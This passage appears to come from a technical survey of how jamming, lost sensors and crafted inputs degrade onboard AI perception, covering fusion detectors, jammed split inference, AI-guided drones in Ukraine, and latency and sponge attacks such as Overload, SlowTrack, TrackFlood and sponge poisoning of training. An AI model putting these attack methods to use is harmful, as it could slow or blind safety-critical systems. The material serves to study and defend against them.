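The first three detectors found almost nothing without lidar, although all six cameras were working. The pictures still contained plenty of information. DETR3D, an older detector that uses only cameras, scored 34.9 on the same kind of data. The combined detectors couldn't use the pictures on their own, so the cameras were not a backup for lidar.

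*Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) explains this for another detector, TransFusion, which uses lidar to suggest where objects might be and camera images only as an aid. Without lidar, it has no suggestions to check, and its score fell from 66.9 to 0 in Park and colleagues' test. BEVFusion instead turns each sensor's data into a map seen from above, joins the two maps and processes them together. It always had both maps during training, so it never had to find objects with one empty.

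The last three detectors in the table were designed to handle missing sensors. CMT and MetaBEV, for example, were trained with one sensor sometimes switched off. Without lidar, they still lost more than 40% of their score but did about as well as a detector built for cameras alone. Such models are one possible substitute for a jammed sensor.

The same dependence appears when only part of the lidar data is lost. Park and colleagues also limited the lidar to a 120-degree view, a third of the full circle, while the cameras still covered every direction. BEVFusion's score fell to 22.0, about a third of its normal 68.5, which is roughly what you would expect if the detector worked normally where it had lidar and found almost nothing elsewhere. CMT scored 43.9.

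Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), in *SB-BEVFusion*, repeated the test of BEVFusion and got similar results: 66.9 with both sensors, 1.1 without lidar and 56.4 without cameras. Small differences between such studies don't mean much because, as *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) points out, they differ in how they corrupt the data and in the model versions and scoring software they use. But a drop from the high sixties to about 1 is far too large for these differences to explain.

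Essl and colleagues also tested the effect of camera and lidar data that no longer match in time. BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score, a broader measure than mAP, fell from 70.3 to 62.8 with the mildest mismatch and to 46.8 with the most severe. Some vehicles synchronise their sensors using satellite time from GNSS, so GNSS interference could cause the same problem. A good onboard clock can cover a short interruption, but false satellite time could cause a mismatch much sooner than a lost signal would.

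*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors with 16 kinds of simulated fault, including bad weather, missing camera views and interference between lidars. On average, each detector kept between 55% and 67% of its normal detection score. Is-Fusion, the most accurate in normal conditions, kept 62%, while CMT, which was slightly less accurate to begin with, kept 67%, so choosing between them by normal score alone would favour the one that copes less well with faults.

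In that benchmark, losing some camera views or many lidar reflections had little effect. Losing both at once did much more damage, because neither sensor could fully make up for the other. Tests that cause one fault at a time can therefore make a system look safer than it is, especially if one source of interference can reach both sensors.

Combining a good sensor with a corrupted one can also give worse results than using the good sensor alone. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) found this in models that label every part of a three-dimensional scene, where faulty or misaligned sensors reduced the scores of leading models by 5 to 16 percentage points. Ignoring a jammed camera may therefore work better than using it, provided that the system can recognise the interference and has a model that works without the camera.

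All of these benchmarks change recorded data instead of jamming a real sensor. Deleting every lidar point imitates a failed sensor fairly well, but real interference can be messier and vary from moment to moment. The scores also don't show whether a car would crash, because a detector loses points for missing a parked car across the street just as it does for missing a pedestrian in the car's path.

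### Confident answers from bad data

A neural network's training data rarely includes much jamming. When the input is very different from that data, the network still does the same calculation and produces an answer, and its confidence score may not indicate that the input was unusual.

Many classifiers turn the raw score *z* of each possible answer into a probability with a formula called softmax:

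*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*(*i*)) / [sum of exp(*z*(*j*)) over all answers *j*]

Suppose an image classifier chooses between a person, an animal and a bush, and gives them raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities and gives the person 94%. It would give the same 94% if the scores came from a picture full of noise, because it only compares the scores with one another. The probabilities must add up to 100%, and there is no option for a picture that shows nothing useful.

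Detectors often score each kind of object separately, so all the scores can be low at once. A completely black frame will therefore usually produce an empty list of detections. A clear picture of an empty field would produce the same list, so a search drone's software could mark an area as searched after receiving only a black frame.

Whether a confidence gate helps depends on how the small model reacts to interference. If the model's confidence drops, the drone sends more pictures to the server, which may be no better at reading them. If its confidence stays high, the drone accepts a wrong answer without sending the picture to the server.

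*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) reviewed research on models that lose one of their inputs and found that the studies measured accuracy almost exclusively. None checked whether the models became suitably less confident. A model that loses its lidar has less information, so its uncertainty should usually grow. If it doesn't, software that uses the model's confidence score will rely too heavily on its predictions.

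Moayedikia also explains why conformal prediction, a common method for measuring uncertainty, can fail here. The method gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and uses the model's errors on a separate collection of examples to choose a set size that will contain the right answer, say, 90% of the time. That guarantee depends on new data resembling the examples, so if the examples all had working lidar, it no longer holds when the lidar fails. Moayedikia's solution is to measure the errors separately for each combination of working sensors. This handles a sensor that is known to be missing, but a jammed sensor may still be sending data.

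Using a second model to check the first also has limits, because both can fail on the same questions. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that answer questions using text, pictures and sound. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, both got an average of 17% wrong with normal inputs and 49% wrong when all three kinds of input were heavily corrupted.

Part of that increase comes from the models making more mistakes. Two unrelated models that each got two-thirds of the questions wrong would have an overlap of 0.5 by chance. Whatever the cause, a second model is less useful as a check when both models use the same damaged data.

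## What happens when the wireless link is jammed?

A search drone can still detect people with its onboard model when its radio link is jammed, but it may stop receiving the server's responses and the operator's commands.

### Constant, random and reactive jamming

A constant jammer transmits all the time. A Wi-Fi radio listens before it transmits and waits if the channel sounds busy, so the jammer keeps it waiting. The jammer also garbles much of what the radio does send. *A Jamming-resilient Algorithm for Self-triggered Network Coordination* (2016) describes the damage with two ratios, the share of its packets that the radio manages to send and the share of sent packets that arrive intact. If both are a half, only a quarter of the data gets through.

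A random jammer switches between transmitting and staying silent, so the link keeps recovering and its average speed can understate the harm. If the jammer blocks the link for one second in every two, the link still averages about half its normal speed, but a drone that needs an answer every 50 ms misses 20 answers in a row.

A reactive jammer transmits only when it senses another device's signal. The drone's radio finds the channel clear and sends normally, but its packets arrive damaged. *A Survey on Wireless Security* (2015) rates this kind of jamming as less damaging than the other two, since the radio can still get access to the channel, but harder to detect. The attack also fails if the drone's signal is too weak for the jammer to notice. Still, *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021) cites experiments in which reactive jamming cut the speed of real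 Wi-Fi networks to almost nothing. According to *Efficiency and detectability of random reactive jamming in carrier sense wireless networks* (2018), a reactive jammer destroys more data when it behaves more aggressively, but it also becomes easier to notice.

Jamming can make a link too slow for AI without cutting it off completely. In *ESWORD* (2023), which tested jamming on an emulated network, Wi-Fi carried up to 11 megabits a second when it avoided the jammer and as little as 4 when it didn't. Sending 64 kilobytes would take 47 ms at the higher speed and 128 ms at the lower one, so only the higher speed would meet the drone's 50 ms deadline.

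### Late features and corrupted features

In split inference, the device sends intermediate output, called features, to a server that runs the remaining layers. Jamming can delay or corrupt these features, depending largely on how the radio handles errors. An ordinary Wi-Fi radio resends damaged packets, so the features arrive intact but late, if they arrive at all. A system can instead accept damaged data to save time, but then the server's layers process incorrect values.

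Features that arrive late from the server describe a scene that has since changed. During a delay of 1.7 seconds, a drone flying at 30 km/h travels 14 metres. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, describes combining the late features with the robot's current camera view as one remedy. Another system can reuse actions it received earlier instead of calling the server, but according to the survey, calling less often can leave the robot with older information.

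Corrupted features don't always cause wrong answers. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) added noise to the features of VGG19, an older image classifier, and found that even severe noise barely reduced its accuracy. But that noise represented ordinary disturbances in the radio link and the device's hardware, and a nearby jammer can be much stronger than the signal.

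### An example with a jammer 30 metres away

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Model Partitioning and Resource Allocation for Anti-Jamming Collaborative Inference*, model both kinds of damage. They calculate the transmission time as

*t* = *S* / [*B* · log₂(1 + SINR)]

where *S* is the size of the features in bits and *B* is the bandwidth. In their simulation, *B* is 1 megahertz, the device transmits at up to 0.23 watts and the jammer at 1 watt. Both signals weaken with the cube of the distance to the server.

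Suppose the device and the jammer are both 30 metres from the server, and the device has 64 kilobytes to send. Both signals weaken equally on the way, so the SINR is almost exactly the ratio of the device's power to the jammer's, 0.23.

| | Without the jammer | With the jammer |
|---|---:|---:|
| SINR | about 850,000 | 0.23 |
| Data rate (megabits per second) | 19.7 | 0.30 |
| Time to send 64 kilobytes (seconds) | 0.03 | 1.7 |
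| Energy used by the transmission (joules) | 0.006 | 0.39 |

When the link is jammed, sending the features takes about 66 times as much time and energy, so jamming also drains the battery. The simulation allows 2 seconds for the whole task, which leaves only 0.3 seconds to run the model.

The formula gives the Shannon limit, a theoretical upper bound on speed. Real radios are slower, with or without a jammer, and many would lose the connection when the interference is four times as strong as the signal.

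The delay depends on the amount of data as much as on the jammer. Wu and colleagues use ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pictures in ten classes. Each picture is only 3,072 bytes uncompressed, and the device could send it past the same jammer in about 0.08 seconds. The first layer of a common version of ResNet-18 for such pictures outputs 65,536 numbers per picture, or roughly 64 kilobytes at one byte each. Bakhtiarnia and colleagues note that ResNet models have no early layer whose output is smaller than the input. Splitting such a model near the start can therefore cause more delay than sending the whole picture.

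For accuracy, Wu and colleagues tested ResNet-18 with different split points and levels of interference, and fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

accuracy = *A* / [1 + exp(−*τ* · (SINR − *φ*))] + *b*

Here *b* is roughly the accuracy when the signal is useless, and *A* + *b* is the accuracy when it is perfect. The curve is halfway between these two accuracies when the SINR equals *φ*, and *τ* sets how steeply it rises. Each split point has its own values of *A*, *b*, *φ* and *τ*. The table shows the formula's results for the five split points, in the order that Wu and colleagues list the values.

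| Split point | Accuracy at SINR 0.23 | At SINR 10 | At SINR 20 | SINR needed for 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 15% | 74% | 94% | 11.1 |
| Second | 11% | 84% | 95% | 9.5 |
| Third | 12% | 37% | 93% | 15.1 |
| Fourth | 6% | 20% | 88% | 17.9 |
| Fifth | 11% | 35% | 94% | 14.3 |

All five split points give about 95% accuracy with a perfect signal. With the jammer 30 metres away, accuracy drops to about 10%, the same as guessing. The choice of split point matters most between these extremes. At a signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR) of 10, moving it can raise accuracy from 20% to 84%.

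In this model, jamming makes accuracy unacceptable well before it makes transmission too slow. At an SINR of 9.5, the lowest that still gives 80% accuracy, the device could send 64 kilobytes in 0.15 seconds. For the link to reach that SINR, the jammer would have to be about 3.5 times as far from the server as the device is, or 104 metres away in this example.

The two formulas don't fit together perfectly. The Shannon limit is the highest speed at which a radio can, in principle, correct nearly all errors, so features sent no faster than that would arrive intact and accuracy wouldn't fall. But the accuracy curve applies to features that arrive damaged. A real system would probably suffer more from one problem than the other, so the model may count some of the harm twice.

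### Choosing the split point, power and server share

Wu and colleagues use these formulas to decide how ten devices should share one server while a jammer is active. They score each device half on speed and half on accuracy. The speed part falls from 1 for an instant answer to 0 for one that takes 2 seconds, and the accuracy part rises from 0 at 80% to 1 at 95%. An answer that takes half a second with 90% accuracy would score 0.71.

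The method adjusts three choices one at a time, holding the other two fixed, and repeats the cycle until the choices stop changing. It doesn't guarantee the best possible result.

It first divides the server's computing power among the devices, giving each a share in proportion to the square root of the work it leaves to the server. A device with four times as much work therefore gets twice the share. This division minimises the total time the server takes on all the tasks.

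Next, it sets the transmit power. A stronger signal improves both speed and accuracy, so each device transmits at the highest power it can without exceeding 0.23 watts or using more than 1 joule per task.

Last, the method picks where each device splits the model. Each device has six options, from sending the raw picture to running the whole model itself, so ten devices have about 60 million combinations. It searches these with a genetic algorithm, which generates many combinations, keeps the ones that score well and varies them to find better ones. Wu and colleagues use a version that includes some mathematics from quantum computing.

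Wu and colleagues compared their method with running everything on the devices, running everything on the server, fixing the transmit power, and using an ordinary genetic algorithm. Their method had the highest score at every jamming power they tried, and its average accuracy stayed above 80%. It wasn't the most accurate of the five, because it gave up some accuracy for speed. They show the gains in graphs and give no percentages.

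Stronger jamming increased the delay for every method except running everything on the devices, which doesn't use the link. With the jammer 30 metres away, no split point that uses the link comes close to 80% accuracy, so a device may have to run everything itself.

The test simulated ten devices running ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in a square 100 metres across, so it doesn't show that the method works with real radios or a larger model. The calculation also assumes that the strength of the interference is known. A real drone would have to measure it, and a random jammer could switch on between the measurement and the transmission.

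Bakhtiarnia and colleagues tested their method of moving the split point at 1 to 128 megabytes a second, but the jammed link in the example carries only 0.037. At that speed, deciding whether to use the link at all is usually more useful than deciding where to put the split point. A drone with a confidence gate loses less when the link is jammed, because it sends only the pictures for which its own model has low confidence.

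### When devices train a model together

Some devices also use the link to improve their models. In federated learning, they train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of their raw data. Chen, Gündüz and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Learning in Wireless Networks*, describe the usual procedure. A server sends the current model to every device, each device trains its copy on its own data and sends back the changes, and the server adds a weighted average of these changes to the shared model:

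new model = old model + [sum of *p*(*i*) · change from device *i*]

The weights *p*(*i*) add up to 1. The server then sends out the new model and the next round begins.

A device can still use the model it already has when this exchange is jammed. A search drone would still detect people, but it would stop learning from the other drones. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2022) distinguishes between jamming the uplink, which keeps a device's changes from reaching the server, and jamming the downlink, which keeps the new model from reaching the device.

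If the server waits for every update, one slow link delays every device. Chen and colleagues calculate total training time as the time per round multiplied by the number of rounds, with each round including the slowest device's transmission. Suppose each round takes 10 seconds of training and 2 seconds of sending, so 100 rounds take 20 minutes. If jamming made one device's transmission 66 times slower, as in the earlier example, the same training would take nearly four hours.

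If the server doesn't wait, it loses whatever the missing device has learned. This matters most when that device's data is unusual. If only one drone in a fleet flies over snow and its updates never arrive, the shared model won't learn to find people in snow.

*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) measured how much accuracy jamming removes in a network of vehicles that learn to detect anomalies and exchange updates directly with their neighbours, without a server. With all links working, the vehicles' average accuracy was 80.0%, and the least accurate vehicle scored 70.3%. When jamming cut every incoming link, each vehicle could learn only from its own data. The average fell to 68.1% and the lowest score to 47.2%. The vehicles that benefit most from their neighbours' data therefore lose more accuracy than the drop in the average suggests.

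A server can limit the delay by combining the updates it has received and adding late ones when they arrive. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists this as a defence, along with backup channels and coding methods that make up for some missing updates. None of these helps for long if a device never gets a message through.

### Why drones in Ukraine run more of their own models

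In the war in Ukraine, link jamming has already changed where AI runs. Most of the small attack drones there send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. In a Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor in late 2024, a Ukrainian official said that most units' hit rates had fallen to 30–50% and that jamming was the main problem.

Developers responded by putting a small computer and a recognition model on the drone. The pilot still finds and confirms the target, but the model then follows it in the camera image and steers the drone over the last stretch without the link. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains why this works against local jammers. These typically protect the area within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable object, and a drone that recognises the object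 from farther away no longer needs its pilot once it enters that area.

CSIS reports that onboard guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, not a controlled test. Onboard guidance also helps with moving targets, inexperienced pilots, hills that block the radio signal, and video delays of two to three seconds, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from resisting jamming.

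According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), neither side was yet using the technology at scale in early June 2025. The institute cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who said in May 2025 that the cameras on small drones couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away, whereas CSIS gives an average of 1 kilometre in combat. Both armies had instead turned to drones that send their video through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming doesn't affect, so the pilot stays in control.

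By November 2025, jamming was ubiquitous on the front line in Ukraine, and Reuters described drones that lock onto a target's image and keep flying towards it after losing contact with the pilot. A pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) said that one 20-kilometre strike would have been impossible without such guidance. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use of this guidance to 2025 on small drones and 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reports that pilots still flew the drones most of the way in June 2026.

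Onboard guidance still depends on the camera, which link jamming leaves untouched. Russian troops have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes to confuse the camera, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Recognition can also fail in other ways. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from early 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A pilot who has lost the link can't correct such a mistake.

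## How can a single input overload a model?

Every frame from the search drone's camera has the same number of pixels, and the neural network at the core of its detector does the same arithmetic on each frame. The steps around that network can vary in how long they take, because removing duplicate boxes takes longer when there are more boxes, and tracking takes longer when there are more objects. An attacker can therefore slow the system down with a picture of ordinary size that makes one of these steps handle far more items than usual.

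Gu and colleagues call this intermediate-work amplification and find it in most of the attacks they survey. Ten times as many items take ten times as long if the step handles each item once, and about a hundred times as long if it compares every item with every other.

The attacker also has to get the extra items into the system. Most published attacks on cameras change the digital image before it reaches the model. These attacks require access to the device or its data connection, and usually a copy of the model. Other attackers project light onto the scene, send false data from another vehicle, or tamper with the model before installation.

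### Too many boxes

A detector often draws several boxes around the same person, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with whatever is left. When 100 boxes surround one person, the first round deletes 99 of them and NMS finishes. If the boxes lie far apart instead, NMS deletes none and has to compare all 4,950 pairs. With 10,000 separate boxes, it would have to compare about 50 million.

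*Phantom Sponges* showed that one fixed pattern of small pixel changes can add "phantom" boxes to many pictures. The pattern was designed to preserve the real detections, so that a drop in accuracy wouldn't reveal the attack. *Overload* (2023) exploited the same weakness in YOLOv5, an older detector, on an NVIDIA NX edge board, and made a single picture take up to ten times as long as normal to process.

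A strong attack makes it hard to preserve the real detections. Gu and colleagues describe a test of Groundswell, the attack mentioned earlier that gave a detector about 188 times as many boxes. It raised the total time to 41.4 ms, past the test's 30 ms limit, but the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. A gentler version preserved 64% of them, which made it harder to notice, but it took 24.0 ms and so stayed within the limit.

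An attacker can overload NMS by altering a detector's stored parameters instead of the image. Gu and colleagues cite an experiment in which flipping 31 bits of these parameters increased the detector's latency by up to 71.6 ms, a factor of 20.4.

### Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

*Latency NMS Attacks*, the retest mentioned earlier, concludes that attacks on NMS in their current form "are just fantasy". Its test framework, EVADE, covered 15 models from the YOLO family and the four attacks whose code was public, including Phantom Sponges and Overload.

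Gu and colleagues report that the attacks transferred poorly. A picture that slowed one version or size of YOLO didn't slow another, so an attacker would need to know exactly which model the drone uses. The fixed patterns of Phantom Sponges and a successor also stopped working on a different collection of pictures, even when both collections showed roads. But the attacks still worked after the model was converted to other file formats, which engineers often do before they install a model on an edge board. Overload also still worked after the model's numbers were rounded to 8 bits.

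The retest's strongest argument is that the detectors limit how many boxes they pass to NMS, to at most 25,000 in YOLOv5 and 8,000 in the newer YOLOv8. When NMS runs on a GPU, neither number is enough to use up a time budget of 100 to 500 ms. On a CPU, however, NMS can take 2 seconds with YOLOv5, while it stays under 500 ms with YOLOv8. A device that uses an old detector and runs NMS on its CPU is therefore still at risk.

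The search drone's 50 ms deadline is also shorter than that budget. Wang and colleagues measured 13 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX under attack, or about 77 ms per frame, which is too slow for the drone.

The evidence for the retest's main defence is weaker. YOLO's software normally returns at most 300 boxes per picture. The retest lowered this limit to 10, and the number of boxes left after non-maximum suppression (NMS) fell from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. But the software applies the limit after NMS has finished, so the lower count doesn't show that NMS ran any faster. The limit protects only the later steps, such as tracking.

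Both sides agree that most of the early attacks would be hard to carry out on a real road. Muller and colleagues criticised them for relying on digital changes or large, highly visible patches, and used a projector instead. Their projected patterns increased the number of detected objects by an average of 506% and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. The retest left this attack out because its code wasn't public, although Jean-Philippe Monteuuis and Jonathan Petit worked on both papers. The retest paper argues, without testing it, that the projector attack has the same weaknesses as Phantom Sponges. The projector measurements, in which even a fast desktop card averaged 175 ms per frame, are the best reason to think "fantasy" is too strong a word.

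### Too many tracks

For each frame, a typical tracker predicts where every known object should now be, matches the new boxes to these predictions, and updates its list of objects. To find the best match, it fills in a table with one row for each tracked object and one column for each box. The table has 400 entries for 20 objects and 20 boxes, but 510,000 for 1,700 objects and 300 boxes. Choosing the best combination of matches can take even longer, because in the worst case the time grows with the cube of the number of objects or boxes, whichever is larger.

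A box that matches nothing starts a new track, which is how the false objects described earlier build up from frame to frame.

Gu and colleagues report that SlowTrack, an attack on the cameras of a self-driving system, on average made the tracking step 453.8 times slower and the whole camera system, from picture to tracked objects, 28.4 times slower. These averages imply, by the slack formula given earlier, that tracking normally took about 6% of the total time. The 95% crash rate mentioned earlier came from a simulator running Baidu's Apollo driving software, in which older attacks caused crashes in about 30% of runs.

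A separate test of SlowTrack used a Jetson AGX Orin with a different detector and a popular tracker called ByteTrack. Tracking time rose about 43-fold, from 3.27 to 139.90 ms. That increase is much smaller than the original figure, but the delay was still long enough to miss four camera frames. A standard tracking accuracy score also fell from 57.19 to 1.08, so the results would have been nearly useless even if they had arrived on time.

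### Detectors that don't need duplicate removal

Some newer detectors are trained to give one box per object, so they don't need NMS. Each examines a fixed number of possible boxes: 8,400 in YOLOv10 and YOLO26, and 300 in RT-DETR. *TrackFlood*, published in September 2026, tested whether this design protects the rest of the system.

The researchers used recorded drives from the KITTI dataset to calculate a fixed pattern of pixel changes for each detector. They added each pattern to 593 other frames and ran the tests on a Jetson AGX Orin with a 33 ms deadline. At the standard strength, no colour value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference people can't see. In a small check on six frames, random noise of the same strength barely changed the number of detections, so the specific pattern seems to matter.

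Only the tracker slowed down, but each cell of the table shows how many times slower detection and tracking became together, followed by the share of frames that missed the deadline.

| Detector and tracker | Standard strength | Twice the strength | Four times the strength |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv10 with ByteTrack | 1.47×, 0% | 2.59×, 0% | 6.90×, 62% |
| YOLOv10 with OC-SORT | 2.11×, 0% | 4.37×, 17% | 13.54×, 100% |
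| YOLO26 with ByteTrack | 1.18×, 0% | 3.08×, 0% | 3.10×, 0% |
| YOLO26 with OC-SORT | 1.37×, 0% | 5.17×, 69% | 5.09×, 72% |
| RT-DETR with ByteTrack | 1.09×, 0% | 1.41×, 0% | 1.90×, 26% |
| RT-DETR with OC-SORT | 1.11×, 0% | 1.51×, 14% | 2.19×, 78% |

At the standard strength, processing with ByteTrack took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long, and neither of these trackers missed a deadline. The last column is a stress test that lets colour values change by up to an eighth of the full scale. OC-SORT, which is slower than ByteTrack even without an attack, already missed deadlines at twice the standard strength.

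YOLO26 hardly slowed any further when the attack went from twice to four times the standard strength, because the attack could add few more boxes. The number of boxes per frame rose from 88 to 98, while YOLOv10's rose from 65 to 238.

A third tracker, BOT-SORT, has no time to spare because it spends an extra 12 to 21 ms per frame working out how the camera has moved. Combined with RT-DETR, it missed 70% of its deadlines at half the standard attack strength, even though the attack slowed the system by only about 1%. At the standard strength, the slowdown was 6% and the share of missed deadlines rose to 85%.

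The results also depend on the pattern and the scene. For RT-DETR, one pattern of standard strength raised the number of boxes per frame from 22.8 to 65.4 and slowed the system by a factor of 1.22. Another pattern of the same strength raised the number to only 36.8 and slowed the system by a factor of 1.09, the figure in the table. Slowdowns were generally largest in crowded scenes. In one recorded drive, the tracker normally followed about 4 objects and took 0.8 ms per frame, but throughout the attack it followed 10 to 17 and took 2.5 to 3.0 ms.

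*TrackFlood* assumes that the attacker knows the model and can change pixels between the camera and the detector. Nobody has yet shown that the attack works with a printed or projected pattern. Many of the phantom objects were things like chairs, umbrellas and a dining table, so a driving system that ignores such objects would discard them before they reached the tracker.

### What a limit on boxes costs

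*TrackFlood* also tested an admission cap, which passes only the highest-scoring boxes to the tracker. The cap is always on, so in a busy scene it throws away real detections even when there is no attack.

| Detector | Most boxes allowed per frame | Normal detections kept | Slowdown under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RT-DETR | no limit | 100% | 1.08× |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07× |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06× |
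| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01× |
| YOLO26 | no limit | 100% | 1.17× |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10× |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03× |

These figures are for ByteTrack and the standard attack, which caused no missed deadlines even without a limit. With RT-DETR, the limit of 10 therefore loses 58% of normal detections to avoid an 8% delay. That would be a bad tradeoff on a city street. A limit could be much more useful against the stronger attacks, but *TrackFlood* reports results for it only at the standard strength. The limit would also lose fewer detections on the search drone, which rarely has ten people and obstacles in view over open country.

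A second version allows at most three boxes in each region of the picture, so that phantoms can't spread out and each start a separate track. It kept 33% of RT-DETR's normal detections with a slowdown of 1.04 times, and 88% of YOLO26's with a slowdown of 1.09 times.

The percentages count all detections equally, even though some matter more than others. The cap could remove a pedestrian with a low score, for example. An attacker who knows about the cap might also be able to give the phantoms higher scores than the real objects, and the tracker would then run on time but follow the phantoms. *TrackFlood* didn't test this. The cap also doesn't stop false tracks from building up over several frames, which is why TrackShield, a related defence, puts limits inside the tracker itself.

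### Lidar and shared sensor data

Lidar detectors usually sort points into small cells and process only the cells that contain points, so the amount of work depends on where the points lie. SlowLiDAR increased the running time of six lidar detection systems by making small changes to the points. It tested the attack on digital data, without interfering with a real lidar. Gu and colleagues describe the increase as significant but give no overall figure.

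Some experimental cars also exchange sensor data, so that one car can detect a pedestrian who is hidden from its own cameras. Each car has to combine the incoming data with its own. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) attacked this step with altered data in messages between vehicles. The attack made the whole process more than 90 times slower, so that one frame took more than 3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in 3 seconds. The attack succeeded in every trial on a test set-up with real vehicles.

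This attack requires sending messages that the victim accepts, but it doesn't require any access to the victim's camera or lidar. A fleet of drones that combined their sensor data could be exposed to it, while a search drone that only uses its own sensors isn't.

### Models that stop early

Some models save time on easy pictures by skipping their later layers. After the first few layers, a small extra classifier makes a prediction, and if its confidence is high enough, the model outputs that prediction and stops. An attacker can alter an easy picture so that the confidence stays low and the model runs every layer.

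DeepSloth kept several image classifiers from stopping early, removing 90–100% of the benefit of doing so. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, accuracy also fell by 75–99%, which made the attack noticeable. In one test, the first layers ran on an edge device and the rest in the cloud. The attack forced 96% of the pictures in one dataset and 99.97% in another to continue to the cloud.

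The average time rose from 0.5 ms to about 11 ms for the first dataset and from 7.4 ms to about 11 ms for the second, giving amplification factors of about 22 and 1.5. The factors differ mainly because the model had been saving more time on the first dataset before the attack. DeepSloth's best-known figure, 1.5 to 5 times, is instead the ratio of the added delay to the roughly 2 ms that the attacker took to alter each picture.

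Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, can save work in a similar way by dropping the patches that matter least. An attack called DeSparsify made three such models keep every patch, which increased computation by 44–100% without changing the answer. Another attack, SlowFormer, needed to alter only about 2% of the image's area.

An attack that forces a model to use all its layers or patches can't make it do more work than the full network requires. If the drone's designers choose a network that meets the 50 ms deadline even when it runs in full, an attack on early stopping will waste some energy but won't make the drone miss the deadline. A confidence gate that offloads doubtful pictures has no such guarantee, because the extra work goes to a shared server, as GateDrain showed.

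### Chips that skip zeros

Many of the numbers inside a neural network are zero, partly because a common building block called ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which an average of 44% of a network's operations involved zeros and had no effect on the answer. Some AI chips save time and energy by skipping these operations. One early design halved energy use and processed 37% more data in the same time.

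A sponge attack on this kind of chip leaves fewer zeros for it to skip. If skipping zeros halves the chip's energy use, an attack that removes every zero can at most double it, back to its level without skipping. Gu and colleagues point out that ordinary GPU software generally doesn't skip zeros, so this attack would probably have little effect on a detector running on the drone's Jetson.

Sponge examples are inputs made to waste energy. The original study of them is known for reporting increases of about 30 times in both time and energy. Those figures are for language models, and most of the increase came from processing and writing more text. The effect on image models was much smaller. A later study, SkipSponge, couldn't reproduce the original results on image classifiers and found that energy use rose by at most about 3%.

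Making a new sponge example for every input also takes a lot of computing. Cinà and colleagues avoid this with sponge poisoning, an attack that tampers with the model's training. They imagine a customer who pays another company to train a model and checks only its accuracy. A dishonest trainer can reward the model for having fewer zeros as well as for giving the right answers. The model then uses more energy on every ordinary input, without further work by the attacker.

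In a simulation of a zero-skipping chip, tampering with 5–15% of the training updates raised energy use by up to 57%, while accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of normal. A 57% increase would shorten battery life to about 85% of normal for a device that spends 30% of its power on inference, as in the earlier example. SkipSponge, which alters a model after training, raised energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%.

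### Tests on phones and wearable sensors

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, took the attack from simulated chips to real phones. They poisoned two compact image classifiers, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, and ran them on phones with several generations of chips. They report a significant increase in energy use on ordinary pictures, and suggest that newer chips with AI accelerators may be more vulnerable than older chips without them.

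That makes sense if the newer chips save more energy by skipping zeros. According to figures they cite, the accelerator in Samsung's Exynos 9820 phone chip performs 3.6 trillion operations per joule when none of a network's weights are zero and 11.5 trillion when three-quarters are. Sponge poisoning mainly changes the values that pass between layers rather than the weights, so these figures show how much a chip's efficiency can depend on zeros, but not how much damage the attack would do. Using more energy also produces more heat, so an attack that drains a phone's battery can also make the phone hot enough to slow its processor.

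The evidence for wearable sensors is much weaker. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) poisoned small models that recognise activities such as walking from a phone's motion sensors. They used two public datasets and poisoned either 10% or all of the training samples. But they ran the models on a desktop PC with an Intel Core i7 processor and an RTX 4070 Ti SUPER graphics card, not on a wearable device.

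Hasan and colleagues found that energy use and delay both rose as the share of poisoned samples grew. Some of the energy readings in their graphs are close to zero because each calculation used too little energy for their measuring software to record properly. The attack wasn't always well hidden, because accuracy dropped noticeably when they poisoned 10% of the samples, though it recovered as they poisoned more.

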